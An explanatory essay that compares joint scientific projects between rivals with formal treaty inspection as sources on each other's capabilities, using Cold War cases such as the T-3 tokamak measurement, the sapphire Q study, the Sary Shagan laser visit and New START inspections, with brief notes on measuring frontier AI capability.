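# Joint scientific work between rivals as an informal way to verify capabilities

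## What is being compared

Governments have several ways to find out what their rivals can build. Satellites photograph factories and missile bases, spies and intercepted messages fill in some of what the photographs miss, and treaties sometimes let each side send inspectors. Joint scientific work is a less official source. Researchers from rival countries carry out a project together, usually for its own sake, and come home with an impression of how good the other side is. The question is whether that impression is a better guide to a rival's capabilities than formal inspection. Much of the experience comes from nuclear weapons, and the same question now comes up with artificial intelligence.

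Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, American inspectors could arrive at a Russian missile base at short notice, pick out a missile and get a warhead count they had good reason to believe. The Americans who went to the Russian city of Sarov in September 1993 came from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and gained a different kind of access through a physics experiment with the institute where Soviet scientists had designed hydrogen bombs. After the experiment, Yuli Khariton, the founder of the Soviet weapons programme, told them, "This work is extraordinary" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2017). Instead of a warhead count, the visitors learned that their hosts excelled at designing explosive generators and that their own side was ahead in instruments. *When science brought Americans and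 Russians together*, an account from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes this division of skills.

### Capability and compliance

Capability here means what a state, laboratory or company can build or do, whether or not any rule forbids it. Compliance is narrower and means keeping within agreed limits. The two are easily confused. Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on arms control verification, complains about loose talk of "capability" in treaty disputes because listeners tend to infer a violation. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the capability to make biological weapons, but having such an industry breaks no treaty. Conversely, rivals learn nothing about a government's strength when it falls out of compliance by missing a reporting deadline.

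Negotiators sometimes leave the gap open on purpose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, so a country could have a device ready in the shaft and still be in full compliance. According to Ifft, the negotiators discussed preparations explicitly, and even clear evidence of apparent preparations would not entitle another state to request an inspection.

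*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the last New START data Russia supplied, for September 1, 2022, it had 1,549 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550. Even if that figure was accurate, it left out much of the arsenal. The treaty's rules counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry, and excluded weapons stored at bomber bases. The limit did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads for its forces, including some 810 long-range warheads in storage and 1,794 shorter-range ones. An analyst who used 1,549 as the measure of Russian nuclear strength would have counted only about a third of that total. Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto the missiles and bombers it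 already has. This would take hours or days for bombers, but could take months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles.

Counts can also make a force look stronger than it is. Russian weapons and forces in Ukraine have performed much less well than experts assumed before the war, and Kristensen and colleagues think some of the same weaknesses may affect the nuclear forces. Counting weapons would not reveal them. Compliance is uncertain too. The US State Department could not determine that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2024, and thought it might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. A few extra warheads would have been a violation, but they would hardly have changed what Russia could do.

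A similar gap has opened in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including ones their developers have not released. One possible measure for a rule is the amount of computation used to train a model. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, relayed a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. He said the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a rule starting at that level could miss strong models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold one-tenth as high.

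Another candidate is pretraining loss, a score for how well a model captures patterns in text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the rival company OpenAI, has proposed common limits for laboratories based partly on this score. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the score does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became more capable.

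### Inspection and joint work

Formal inspection means checks under an agreement that fixes what inspectors may see, measure and demand. The checks range from short-notice visits to permanent monitoring at a factory gate, but in every case inspectors have only the rights written in the agreement. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the working principle as "everything not explicitly allowed is banned" and explains it by reciprocity. Each side gets the same rights at the other's bases, so each negotiator wants inspectors to see a great deal abroad and little at home.

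Inspectors therefore do not try to measure capability in general. In defending New START, the Arms Control Association argued that verification provisions make sense only in relation to agreed limits. Hosts have also resisted wider inspections. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarises the old Soviet position as being that attempts to verify military activities without disarmament were tantamount to espionage. It is a little unfair, then, to fault inspectors for not bringing back a full picture of a rival's strength, since the host admitted them on condition that they would not seek one. Their findings still help others estimate that strength. Kristensen and colleagues describe how analysts used to work backwards from the New START totals to estimate how Russia had divided its warheads among its forces.

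Joint work means scientists from rival parties carry out a shared task. Discussing a task or touring the place where someone else performs it does not count. Each side has to contribute something the other needs, so each has some chance to see how well the other does its part. That chance is much better when the work is co-located, with both teams in one place, watching each other.

Scientists from rival countries have many kinds of contact short of joint work. The table lists forms of contact from loosest to closest.

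| Form of contact | What each side can see | Is it joint work? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Data, methods and results that the other side chooses to send | Only where the authors shared the research itself, often at a distance |
| Conferences | Finished results, and how the speakers answer questions | No |
| Guided visits | Buildings, equipment and people of the host's choosing | No |
| Joint experiments | The other team at work on one task, including what goes wrong | Yes |
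| Resident staff | Daily routine over months or years | Yes, if the residents take part in the work |
| Shared facilities | How the partner builds, runs and repairs equipment on which both sides rely | Yes |

Joint papers are the easiest form of contact to count, so they get more prominence as evidence of access than they deserve. American and Chinese authors published about 55,000 papers together in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. Those totals do not distinguish people who worked in the same laboratory for a year from people who only exchanged a spreadsheet.

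The table is ordered by closeness, but a visitor does not always learn more further down it. On a guided visit to Sarov in 1992, Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, was surprised by the simulations that Russian scientists had managed to produce on inferior computers, according to CISAC. Conferences, by contrast, can go on for decades without settling much. American and Soviet scientists first presented plutonium results to each other in the 1950s, and their results conflicted until the two sides began to work on the metal together in the late 1990s.

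Two cases are borderline. Inspectors who live beside a missile factory for years are resident staff in the everyday sense, but they monitor what leaves the plant and have no part in making it, so their presence is formal inspection. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out an underground nuclear test while the other side monitored it on site, was both joint work and inspection, because it was a shared technical task and a trial of methods for checking a treaty. This overlap is one reason to doubt that joint work and inspection are always competing methods.

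Neither inspections nor joint scientific projects produce a judgement by themselves. Ifft separates monitoring, the gathering of relevant data, from verification, the political judgement of whether a party is complying. Inspection teams under the US–Russian treaties may therefore report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Similarly, scientists return from a joint project with impressions that someone else has to turn into an estimate, though there is often no agreed form for reporting them.

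### Four measures of what each reveals

"Reveals more" can mean several things, and a source that does well in one sense may do badly in another. One sense is depth, or how much an observer learns about what he or she sees. Treaty inspection is shallow by design. New START was the first treaty under which inspectors verified the actual number of warheads on a missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*; earlier rules credited each missile with a set load. The inspectors still learned nothing about how the warheads worked. When negotiators have considered measuring warheads directly, they have wanted instruments with an "information barrier", which would let inspectors confirm a few key characteristics without seeing the rest of the data. A physicist who has run an experiment with weapons designers knows something about how they reason and what they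 do when the apparatus fails, but may have learned nothing about any actual weapon.

Coverage is how much of the rival's programme the other side can see. Iraq, whose secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991, is the standard warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had been concentrating on material and facilities that governments declared to it. Mayhew and colleagues draw from such cases a distinction between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accurately described, and a complete one, in which nothing is missing. Inspectors can confirm that a declaration is correct and still be wrong about whether it is complete. Joint projects usually cover even less, since a single experiment may give access to only one building in a closed city. A treaty such as New START, by contrast, required each side to supply data on a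 whole class of weapons, and inspectors could check a sample of it.

Reliability is how hard the observer is to deceive. Inspectors have advantages that scientific guests lack, such as short notice, a choice of sites and a unique identifier on every missile. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START negotiations, told a Senate committee that each side would have "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies" between reports and reality, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. But Calogero, Goldberger and colleagues, in *Introduction*, judged the usefulness of on-site inspection "vastly overrated". Even a clean report from good inspectors is not conclusive because, as Ifft observes, they may have gone to the wrong site, gone at the wrong time or missed the person who knew. Guests on a joint project face the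 same difficulty, and they also face selective display, because the host decides what they see and may want its programme to seem stronger or weaker than it is.

Joint work and inspection each have two kinds of drawbacks. One is leakage, the useful knowledge that a party gives its rival in the process. Leakage occurs in inspection too, although people associate it with scientific exchange. Mayhew and colleagues point out that detailed, current data about missiles can help the other side target them. In AI, fear of leakage already limits what outside assessors can pass on. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR received extensive access from Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its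 main conclusions, but its readers, including rival developers, had to take much of the evidence on trust.

The other disadvantage is losing access when relations sour. A state that has come to rely on one source of information may have let others lapse, and the rival's programme continues after the visits stop. In autumn 2016, Hecker noted in *Nuclear cooperation essential* that within a month two US–Russian nuclear agreements had been suspended and a third had ended. A treaty offers little protection against this. Russia has supplied no New START data since September 2022, Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. SIPRI records this as the end of official declarations as a public source on the two arsenals.

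These measures trade off against one another. The closer two teams work, the more each learns about the other, so greater depth tends to mean more leakage. Wider coverage means more sites and more disruption, and hosts resist both. Much of the disagreement about joint work comes from people weighting these four measures differently.

Those who care most about depth think joint work reveals more than inspection. The Quincy Institute, for instance, says that in earlier rivalries the United States kept channels open where "visibility into the rival's capabilities was strategically valuable". Those who care most about deception prefer formal inspection, because it gives the observer definite rights and produces findings that others can check against a declaration. A third group thinks joint work gives a rival more information than it yields in return, particularly when one partner has more to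 learn or is better at keeping secrets. A fourth thinks joint work prepares the way for inspection, since scientists who have solved a measurement problem together can tell their governments what can be checked and what each side would be willing to show.

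## The view that working together reveals more than inspection

Those who think joint work reveals more than inspection argue that capability depends on the habits and judgement of the people who run the equipment as well as on the equipment itself, and that an outsider has to see those people at work to gauge it. The host also cannot fully control the outcome of a shared task, because the apparatus works or fails in front of both teams, whereas a guide on a tour can simply announce a result. Pretence is harder to keep up over weeks of contact with people who know the subject. They add that inspectors learn only what their agreement lets them see.

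Different people support different parts of this case. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, has made the argument about skill in most detail, though he was writing about laboratories, not treaties. In 1968, when Western physicists doubted his results, Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, acted on the idea of a shared test by inviting some of them to measure for themselves. The belief that pretence is hard to keep up comes mostly from scientists who have done such work. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that after a week with a colleague, "you either trust them or you don't".

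Don Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist, described the limits of inspection in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion in Los Alamos Science about the laboratory's dealings with Russia. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. To check a test, one side could lower a cable into a hole near the other side's device and calculate the size of the explosion from the speed of the shock wave along the cable. A cable that close could also pick up secrets about the device, so American and Soviet specialists designed equipment to prevent inspectors from learning anything except the explosion's size.

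During the trial of this method in 1988, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, shipped two very fast oscilloscopes to the Nevada test site. The rules barred anyone from using them at full range because they could have recorded classified details. Eilers recalled that the American side had nothing like them, and thought Mikhailov had sent them to shake everybody up. The Americans therefore learned something about Soviet instruments that the agreed measurement would not have revealed. But five years later, the Americans who worked at Sarov judged their own side ahead in instruments, so these two showpieces may not have been typical of Soviet instruments.

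Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner apply these ideas to policy on China in a 2025 paper for the Quincy Institute. They say that joint research on materials let American groups compare their techniques with Chinese ones and improved American awareness of what China could do, even when it led to no product. Without such projects, they warn, the United States risks "technological surprise". They also argue that the United States loses more than China does, because Chinese scientists can still read open American publications, while Americans lose their early view of Chinese advances, more of which now appear in Chinese-language journals. The argument is plausible, but the paper's examples are thin and less well documented than older cases. For instance, the paper mentions American and Chinese laboratories exchanging methods for 3D printing light alloys but doesn't record what either side found out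 about the other.

### Skill that nobody had written down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) gives a working definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge or skill that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, pass on in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that for about 20 years only a group in Moscow could make.

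The quality factor, or Q, of a material describes how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration halves in about 0.22 × Q/f seconds. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. At that Q, the vibration of a small sample vibrating 40,000 times a second would take about 37 minutes to halve. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷, at which the same vibration would halve in less than five minutes. Physicists cared about the difference because mirrors with a high Q would make detectors of gravitational waves more sensitive. The early Soviet work also had a military side, in gyroscopes for guiding cruise missiles.

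Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Moscow figure and failed, and some Western physicists came to doubt it. One reason to believe it was that honest mistakes tend to make Q look too low, because energy can leak out of a vibrating crystal in many ways but hardly ever leaks in. But cheating would have been very easy, for instance by putting a false time scale on the chart. The Moscow crystals might also have been special ones grown for military purposes, and according to Collins the Russians apparently did nothing to clear that up.

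In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high Q in either place, but within days the Glasgow physicists were sure that the Moscow results were right. They had seen the care that went into the work, and when Checkhov predicted that a change would make a reading worse, it did.

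Checkhov left the Glasgow group a piece of sapphire that he said could reach a Q of 10⁸. They tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks and reached only about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had said. They still believed him. In June 1999, after he had returned with another crystal and they had spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result from a crystal grown in America, which showed that the high Q did not depend on Russian sapphire. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

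*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail on what the Glasgow group had been missing. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay with a laser. Any energy that escapes into the thread or its clamp spoils the result. The Glasgow physicists had used steel piano wire. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk, kept it as short as possible and pumped out the air for about half as long, saving the best vacuum for the final run.

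The thread also needed a film of grease. A book by the Moscow group had mentioned pork fat, but there are no words for the right amount, and Checkhov sometimes drew the thread across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group said that above all they learned patience. They had been tempted to accept a reading after a morning of similar results, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days.

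Collins sorts tacit knowledge into five kinds, which can overlap in a single technique.

| Kind | Why it does not get across on paper | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Perhaps the rougher vacuum that saved time on early runs |
| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different details, so the newcomer does not know what to ask | The very short thread |
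| Ostensive | The expert has to point, show or let the other person feel | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The expert does not know that a habit matters | Some features of the thread and its preparation |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None that Collins could see |

The sapphire study is good evidence that capability lies partly in people. The Moscow group could do something well beyond its competitors, and two decades of publication had neither taught others to do it nor convinced everyone that the group could. The study is weaker evidence that working together exposes false claims. The Glasgow physicists believed in the high Q about a year before they saw one, because of Checkhov's skill and manner. They were right, but a skilled colleague who was lying about one number might have convinced them too. By the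 time they had proof, they had also acquired the technique themselves, which a host with military secrets would count as leakage.

### The temperature of T-3

The fusion case includes a more direct measurement. Fusion researchers try to release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which requires a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. A tokamak holds the plasma in a ring-shaped chamber with magnetic fields, one of which comes from a current in the plasma itself. In August 1968, at a conference near Novosibirsk in Siberia, Artsimovich announced that Soviet tokamaks, including one called T-3, had reached electron temperatures of more than 10 million degrees and held them for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Princeton's competing design, the stellarator, had never exceeded one million degrees or one millisecond, according to *August 1968*, a short history by ITER,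 the international project building a giant tokamak in France.

The results also contradicted what many physicists had concluded from other machines, that a plasma loses its heat faster as it gets hotter, at a rate given by Bohm's formula. Smirnov (2009) recounts in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* that tokamaks kept their energy about ten times longer than the formula predicted. Lyman Spitzer of Princeton had already questioned the Soviet methods, which inferred the temperature from the plasma's magnetic effects and from atoms escaping from it. At Novosibirsk, Mel Gottlieb, the director of Princeton's plasma laboratory, told Artsimovich that he must have measured "runaway electrons", very fast particles that can make the plasma as a whole seem hotter than it is.

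Valery Chuyanov, who worked at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow at the time, later said that the Soviet team had been careful to report less than its instruments indicated. Outsiders had no way of knowing that, so Artsimovich offered to let Sebastian Pease, the director of the British fusion laboratory at Culham, send his own people to Moscow with their own equipment.

Culham had spent five years developing a method that could answer Gottlieb's objection. Its scientists fired a laser pulse of a single colour into a plasma and collected the light that bounced off the electrons. An electron's motion shifts the colour of the light slightly, so the spread of colours shows how fast most of the electrons are moving, and so how hot they are. A small group of runaway electrons would have produced a different spread.

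ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest, Derek Robinson and a technician, Harry Jones, set up in Moscow in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. The trip needed top-level clearance, according to *Mission to Moscow*, an anniversary piece from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The hosts opened up their machine, T-3, so that the visitors could fit windows in it. The generators under T-3 shook the floor where the laser had to stand, technical problems multiplied and the Russians grew impatient.

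ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* describes a memoir in which Forrest wrote that the first unambiguous signal came on 22 July. By early August the team had aimed its laser into 88 plasma shots and calculated temperatures mostly around 10 million degrees. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in Nature that November, gives a range of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or up to nearly 12 million degrees. The measurements agreed with those from other techniques wherever the team could compare them directly.

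Princeton decided at once to convert its stellarator into a tokamak, and six months later the rebuilt machine matched T-3. Other laboratories in the United States, France, Japan and Germany also adopted the design. According to Smirnov, the Moscow experiment made tokamaks the main direction of magnetic fusion research worldwide.

The T-3 case shows that a shared task can reveal things a tour cannot. If Artsimovich had walked Gottlieb around the machine, Gottlieb would have seen a ring of metal and some dials, and the two men could have gone on arguing about runaway electrons. An independent instrument pointed at the plasma settled the matter. In that respect the British did much the same job as inspectors, and friendship mattered less to the result than at Glasgow. But few inspectors could have asked a host to cut into its best machine, or stayed for months to get the equipment working.

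The team also noticed things it had not been sent to measure. Forrest remembered that most of the Soviet equipment looked crude, apart from an occasional sophisticated item that the visitors assumed was military. The hosts were also gathering information. When Robinson and his wife remarked at breakfast that a kitchen bulb had burnt out, someone replaced it while she was out shopping.

### The lasers at Sary Shagan

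The work on T-3 confirmed a Soviet strength. Twenty years later, a group of Americans went to examine a Soviet capability that their government feared and reported that it was small. Sary Shagan, beside Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan, was the main Soviet test range for defences against aircraft and missiles. In 1985 the US Defense and State departments published a picture of the site with a powerful laser beam rising from it, and wrote in the caption that its lasers "could be used in an antisatellite role today" and perhaps against ballistic missiles later.

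On 8 July 1989 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov took ten Americans there. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that also works on arms control, had organised the party, which included three congressmen, two journalists and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. Von Hippel's report on the visit appeared alongside an article by Velikhov, *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. Von Hippel wrote that official descriptions had led the group to expect something like the two-megawatt laser the United States had built in New Mexico. They found 19 small ruby lasers with a combined average power of about 100 watts, and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser.

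Only one or two kilowatts of that larger beam reached the mirrors that aimed it at the sky, according to NRDC's *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (1989), a set of fact sheets based on the visitors' notes and the hosts' briefings. The computer dated from the 1960s and used punched cards. The staff said they used the lasers to track aircraft and had tried to track a satellite fitted with a reflector, but had not managed to do so continuously.

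The visitors could check some of the hosts' claims for themselves. Any laser hidden elsewhere in the building would have had to send its beam via one mirror, 30 centimetres across. That mirror was uncooled and exposed to outside air and dust, so a high-power beam would have heated the dust and burnt through the reflective coating. Von Hippel also calculated that even a perfectly focused 20-kilowatt beam would be much weaker than sunlight by the time it reached a satellite.

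After Pentagon analysts had watched the group's videotape, a spokesman said they still believed that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The visitors maintained that the laser would need to be 1,000 times more powerful. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, objected that they had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger programme. The Pentagon had an interest in the answer, since it was citing Soviet anti-satellite weapons to support its own $94.5 million request for similar work. The visitors had the stronger case about this building, given the uncooled, exposed mirrors and the low stated power of the lasers.

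Their conclusions about the rest of the Soviet programme had less support. They spent about three hours at the site and had no laser specialist with them, because final permission came only after they had reached the Soviet Union. CIA analysts told them afterwards that there might be a "facility B" at Sary Shagan, and American officials also wondered about a site in the mountains above Dushanbe. About a kilometre from the lasers, the group saw a huge empty underground room, which their hosts said had been meant for a high-powered laser in a project abandoned at an early stage. This fits Velikhov's account of a beam-weapon programme that the government stopped around 1972 after Soviet scientists had criticised it, but he was also the host, so his account is not independent evidence.

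The physicist James Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, raised two further objections. The Soviet Union had launched a one-megawatt laser called Polyus in May 1987, he wrote, and it had two years between the first proposal of a visit to Sary Shagan and the visit itself to remove anything it wanted to hide there. Smithsonian Magazine's *Soviet Star Wars* describes the launch more cautiously. It reports a prototype laser satellite on the launch pad, but says the armed version was real, "or at least the plan was".

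An internal Soviet document bears on the suspicion that someone had cleared the buildings. In *Reference note*, written in February 1987 when he first proposed the visit, Velikhov told his own side that the equipment inside matched Moscow's public statements and had thousands of times too little power to destroy a satellite. He wanted Americans to see it because that would expose a false claim. The head of Soviet air defence opposed the visit, arguing that visitors might guess future plans. The note is not neutral, since Velikhov was arguing for a visit, but he had little reason to mislead his own leaders about what the guests would find. It makes a hurried removal from these buildings less likely, but it is not evidence about other sites.

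By the distinction drawn earlier, Sary Shagan was a guided visit and not joint work, although people who favour scientific contact often cite it. The visit succeeded because the claim was about large, visible hardware. A laser that can destroy satellites needs power, cooling and suitable mirrors, and a competent physicist can see within hours that they are missing. Nobody could have judged Checkhov's skill with a thread on such a visit. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989) reports that a Soviet delegation also visited an American laser test site, run by TRW in California, in December 1989 after months of planning by arms negotiators from both countries, and that Washington hoped this would help its proposal for regular visits between laboratories.

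### Copying a rival's machine at home

Scientists can also test a rival's claim by building the same device at home. Alexander Pavlovskii, a physicist at Sarov, designed generators that use high explosives to crush a metal conductor around a magnetic field. The field cannot escape quickly, so it grows stronger as the space shrinks. In the ideal case, halving the radius of a cylinder makes the field inside four times as strong. Max Fowler of Los Alamos worked on the same problem and for years knew Pavlovskii only from his papers.

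In the early 1980s the US Air Force was so impressed by the published performance of one of these generators that it asked Los Alamos to duplicate it. According to Fowler's account in Los Alamos Science, the laboratory presented some of the results at a conference in 1983 with Pavlovskii in the audience. Pavlovskii asked awkward questions until Fowler admitted that the Americans had copied Pavlovskii's generator to see whether it worked as well as he said. The copy exceeded the published figures in one respect but fell short in the one Fowler cared about. Years later Pavlovskii asked why they had not ordered a generator from him.

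The copy tested a weapons laboratory's claim while that laboratory was still closed to foreigners. The Soviet side disclosed nothing beyond what it had already published, and no host could control the result. So joint work is not the only way to check a rival's claims about its abilities. The Americans had already learned some things before then from papers alone. John Shaner of Los Alamos said that he and his colleagues had a good idea of the quality of Soviet work on shock waves from decades of reading it.

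Still, copying gives a clear answer only when the copy works. When Fowler's generator fell short, either Pavlovskii had overstated its performance or the Americans had missed something in building it, and they could not tell which from the papers. With sapphire, Western laboratories failed for years to reproduce a true result. An analyst who judged Soviet ability by their failures would have put it at about an eighth of its real level. An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had matched the Moscow results independently, using a tungsten wire, so contact is not always needed. But that was a month after Glasgow's success and some 20 years after the first Soviet reports.

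### Chosen successes

A sceptic can fairly say that people remember these stories because they ended well. Artsimovich and Braginsky were telling the truth and wanted outsiders to believe them. Velikhov wanted his guests to find weak lasers and knew that they would. When a host completely fools a visiting scientist, nobody writes up the mistake, so any collection of known cases will contain too many successes and cannot show how often working together gives the right answer.

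The cases do show how working together can reveal more than inspection, and they support some of the premises better than others. There is strong evidence, mainly from the sapphire case, that capability lies partly in people and practice. The T-3 case supports the claim that a shared task can answer questions a tour could not, at least where the visitors bring their own instrument, while Sary Shagan shows that a tour is sometimes enough. None of the cases tests whether long contact makes pretence hard to sustain. No host is known to have kept up a pretence for weeks, and the Glasgow physicists had stopped looking for one after a few days.

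Inspectors do face limits, as the shielded cables at the nuclear test sites show. But these limits are a reason for joint work only if a host lets scientific guests see more than it would let inspectors see. Artsimovich did, whereas the Soviet plan for Sary Shagan kept visitors to a fixed route of four hours, including travel. Velikhov recommended that plan to his colleagues as a security measure.

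In each case, too, somebody had already made a claim that others could check, whether a temperature, a Q, a generator's output or the Pentagon's picture of a laser. A government hiding a capability makes no such claim and has no reason to invite a rival's scientists to where the work is done.

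## The view that formal inspection is the more reliable source

People who trust formal inspection more than joint work argue that a government can be obliged to admit inspectors, while visiting scientists depend on its goodwill. A government with something to hide wants neither, but it may have signed an agreement that requires it to accept inspections. Inspectors then have a right of entry, a written declaration to check, some choice of where to look and instruments that both sides have approved, and a commission hears any disputes with their hosts.

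On this view, a refused inspection is more informative than a cancelled joint experiment. A state that turns inspectors away has broken a promise, which others can hold against it, whereas guests may never learn whether their host cancelled an experiment to protect a secret or because it had run out of money. The prospect of inspection may also change how a state behaves. Warner told the Senate that New START's inspections would deter cheating as well as detect it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

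### An inspection under New START

The US government explained the treaty's procedures to the Senate in *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Twice a year each side gave the other figures for its long-range missiles, bombers and launchers, including the number of warheads on the missiles at each base. Between these updates it sent notifications. For example, if it took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, it told the other side within five days. Each side also gave 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite.

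An American team checking the Russian figures gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival at one of two agreed airports. It named the base it would inspect only after landing, within four hours. Starting an hour after that, the Russians could not remove missiles, or any container large enough to hold one, from the base, and they could not open silo doors or start work on fitting or removing warheads. They had 24 hours to bring the team to the site. If more than half of a base's land-based missiles were away, the Americans could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection.

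At the base, the escorts gave the American team a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The team leader then picked one missile to examine. The Russians therefore had to commit to a figure for every missile before they knew which one the Americans would want to see.

This was a good way to catch large-scale cheating. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than the list showed, and inspectors chose missiles at random. A single inspection would have a 10 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile, but ten inspections, the most the treaty allowed at such bases in a year, would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. If only one missile in a hundred was overloaded, the cheater would have a 90 percent chance of going undetected that year.

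Inspectors could use a satellite receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened it and removed the missile's front section, which carries the warheads. The crew could prepare this section out of sight, but only in a room that the inspectors had already searched for spare warheads. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the section from no more than five metres away and count the warheads.

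The team leader wrote a report of what the Russians had declared and what the team had seen, and both sides signed it. The inspectors could record an ambiguity in the report, and the hosts could add a clarification. Either government could take a remaining disagreement to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Russia, for example, complained that it could not verify that launchers the United States had converted to other uses would never carry nuclear weapons again. The United States replied that it had followed the agreed procedures, and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, noted that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. The two governments could discuss the dispute in the commission, which had no judge to decide who was right.

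### Counting without seeing

The inspectors never saw a bare warhead. The hosts could cover each one, as long as the covers did not prevent an accurate count. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones. If the hosts said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, they had to convince the inspectors, which they could do by letting them use a neutron detector. Inspectors could not take photographs themselves, and they spoke to base staff only through escorts. Dumbacher (2026) relates in *Nukes Without Limits* that the rules on equipment went down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

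Arrangements like these, which let inspectors check an agreed fact without seeing other secrets, are called managed access. The shielded cables in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment served the same purpose. Managed access suits warheads because inspectors can count them under a cover. Visits to biological sites, which have nothing comparable to count, have failed.

A narrow question makes inspection acceptable to the host and the answer easier to defend. An inspector counting the warheads on a missile does not need to know what is inside them. Two inspectors are also unlikely to disagree for long about whether there are three or four, whereas visitors to a laboratory may disagree about how good its physicists are without being able to prove each other wrong.

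But the count doesn't show how good the warheads are, and it reveals little about the next generation. New START did require each side to exhibit new types of missile, and the two sides could exchange telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, from up to five test launches a year. The country that ran the tests chose which launches to share, though, so this had some of the weaknesses of selective display. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty also dropped an earlier agreement's permanent monitoring of the missile factory at Votkinsk.

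New START did not cover some new weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone among them. It also cites a 2025 American intelligence assessment that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The treaty's inspectors had no right to inspect any of these.

### When Russia refused

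Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as those for storage and repair. Both used all 18 in 2011. By April 2020, ten years after the treaty was signed, they had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

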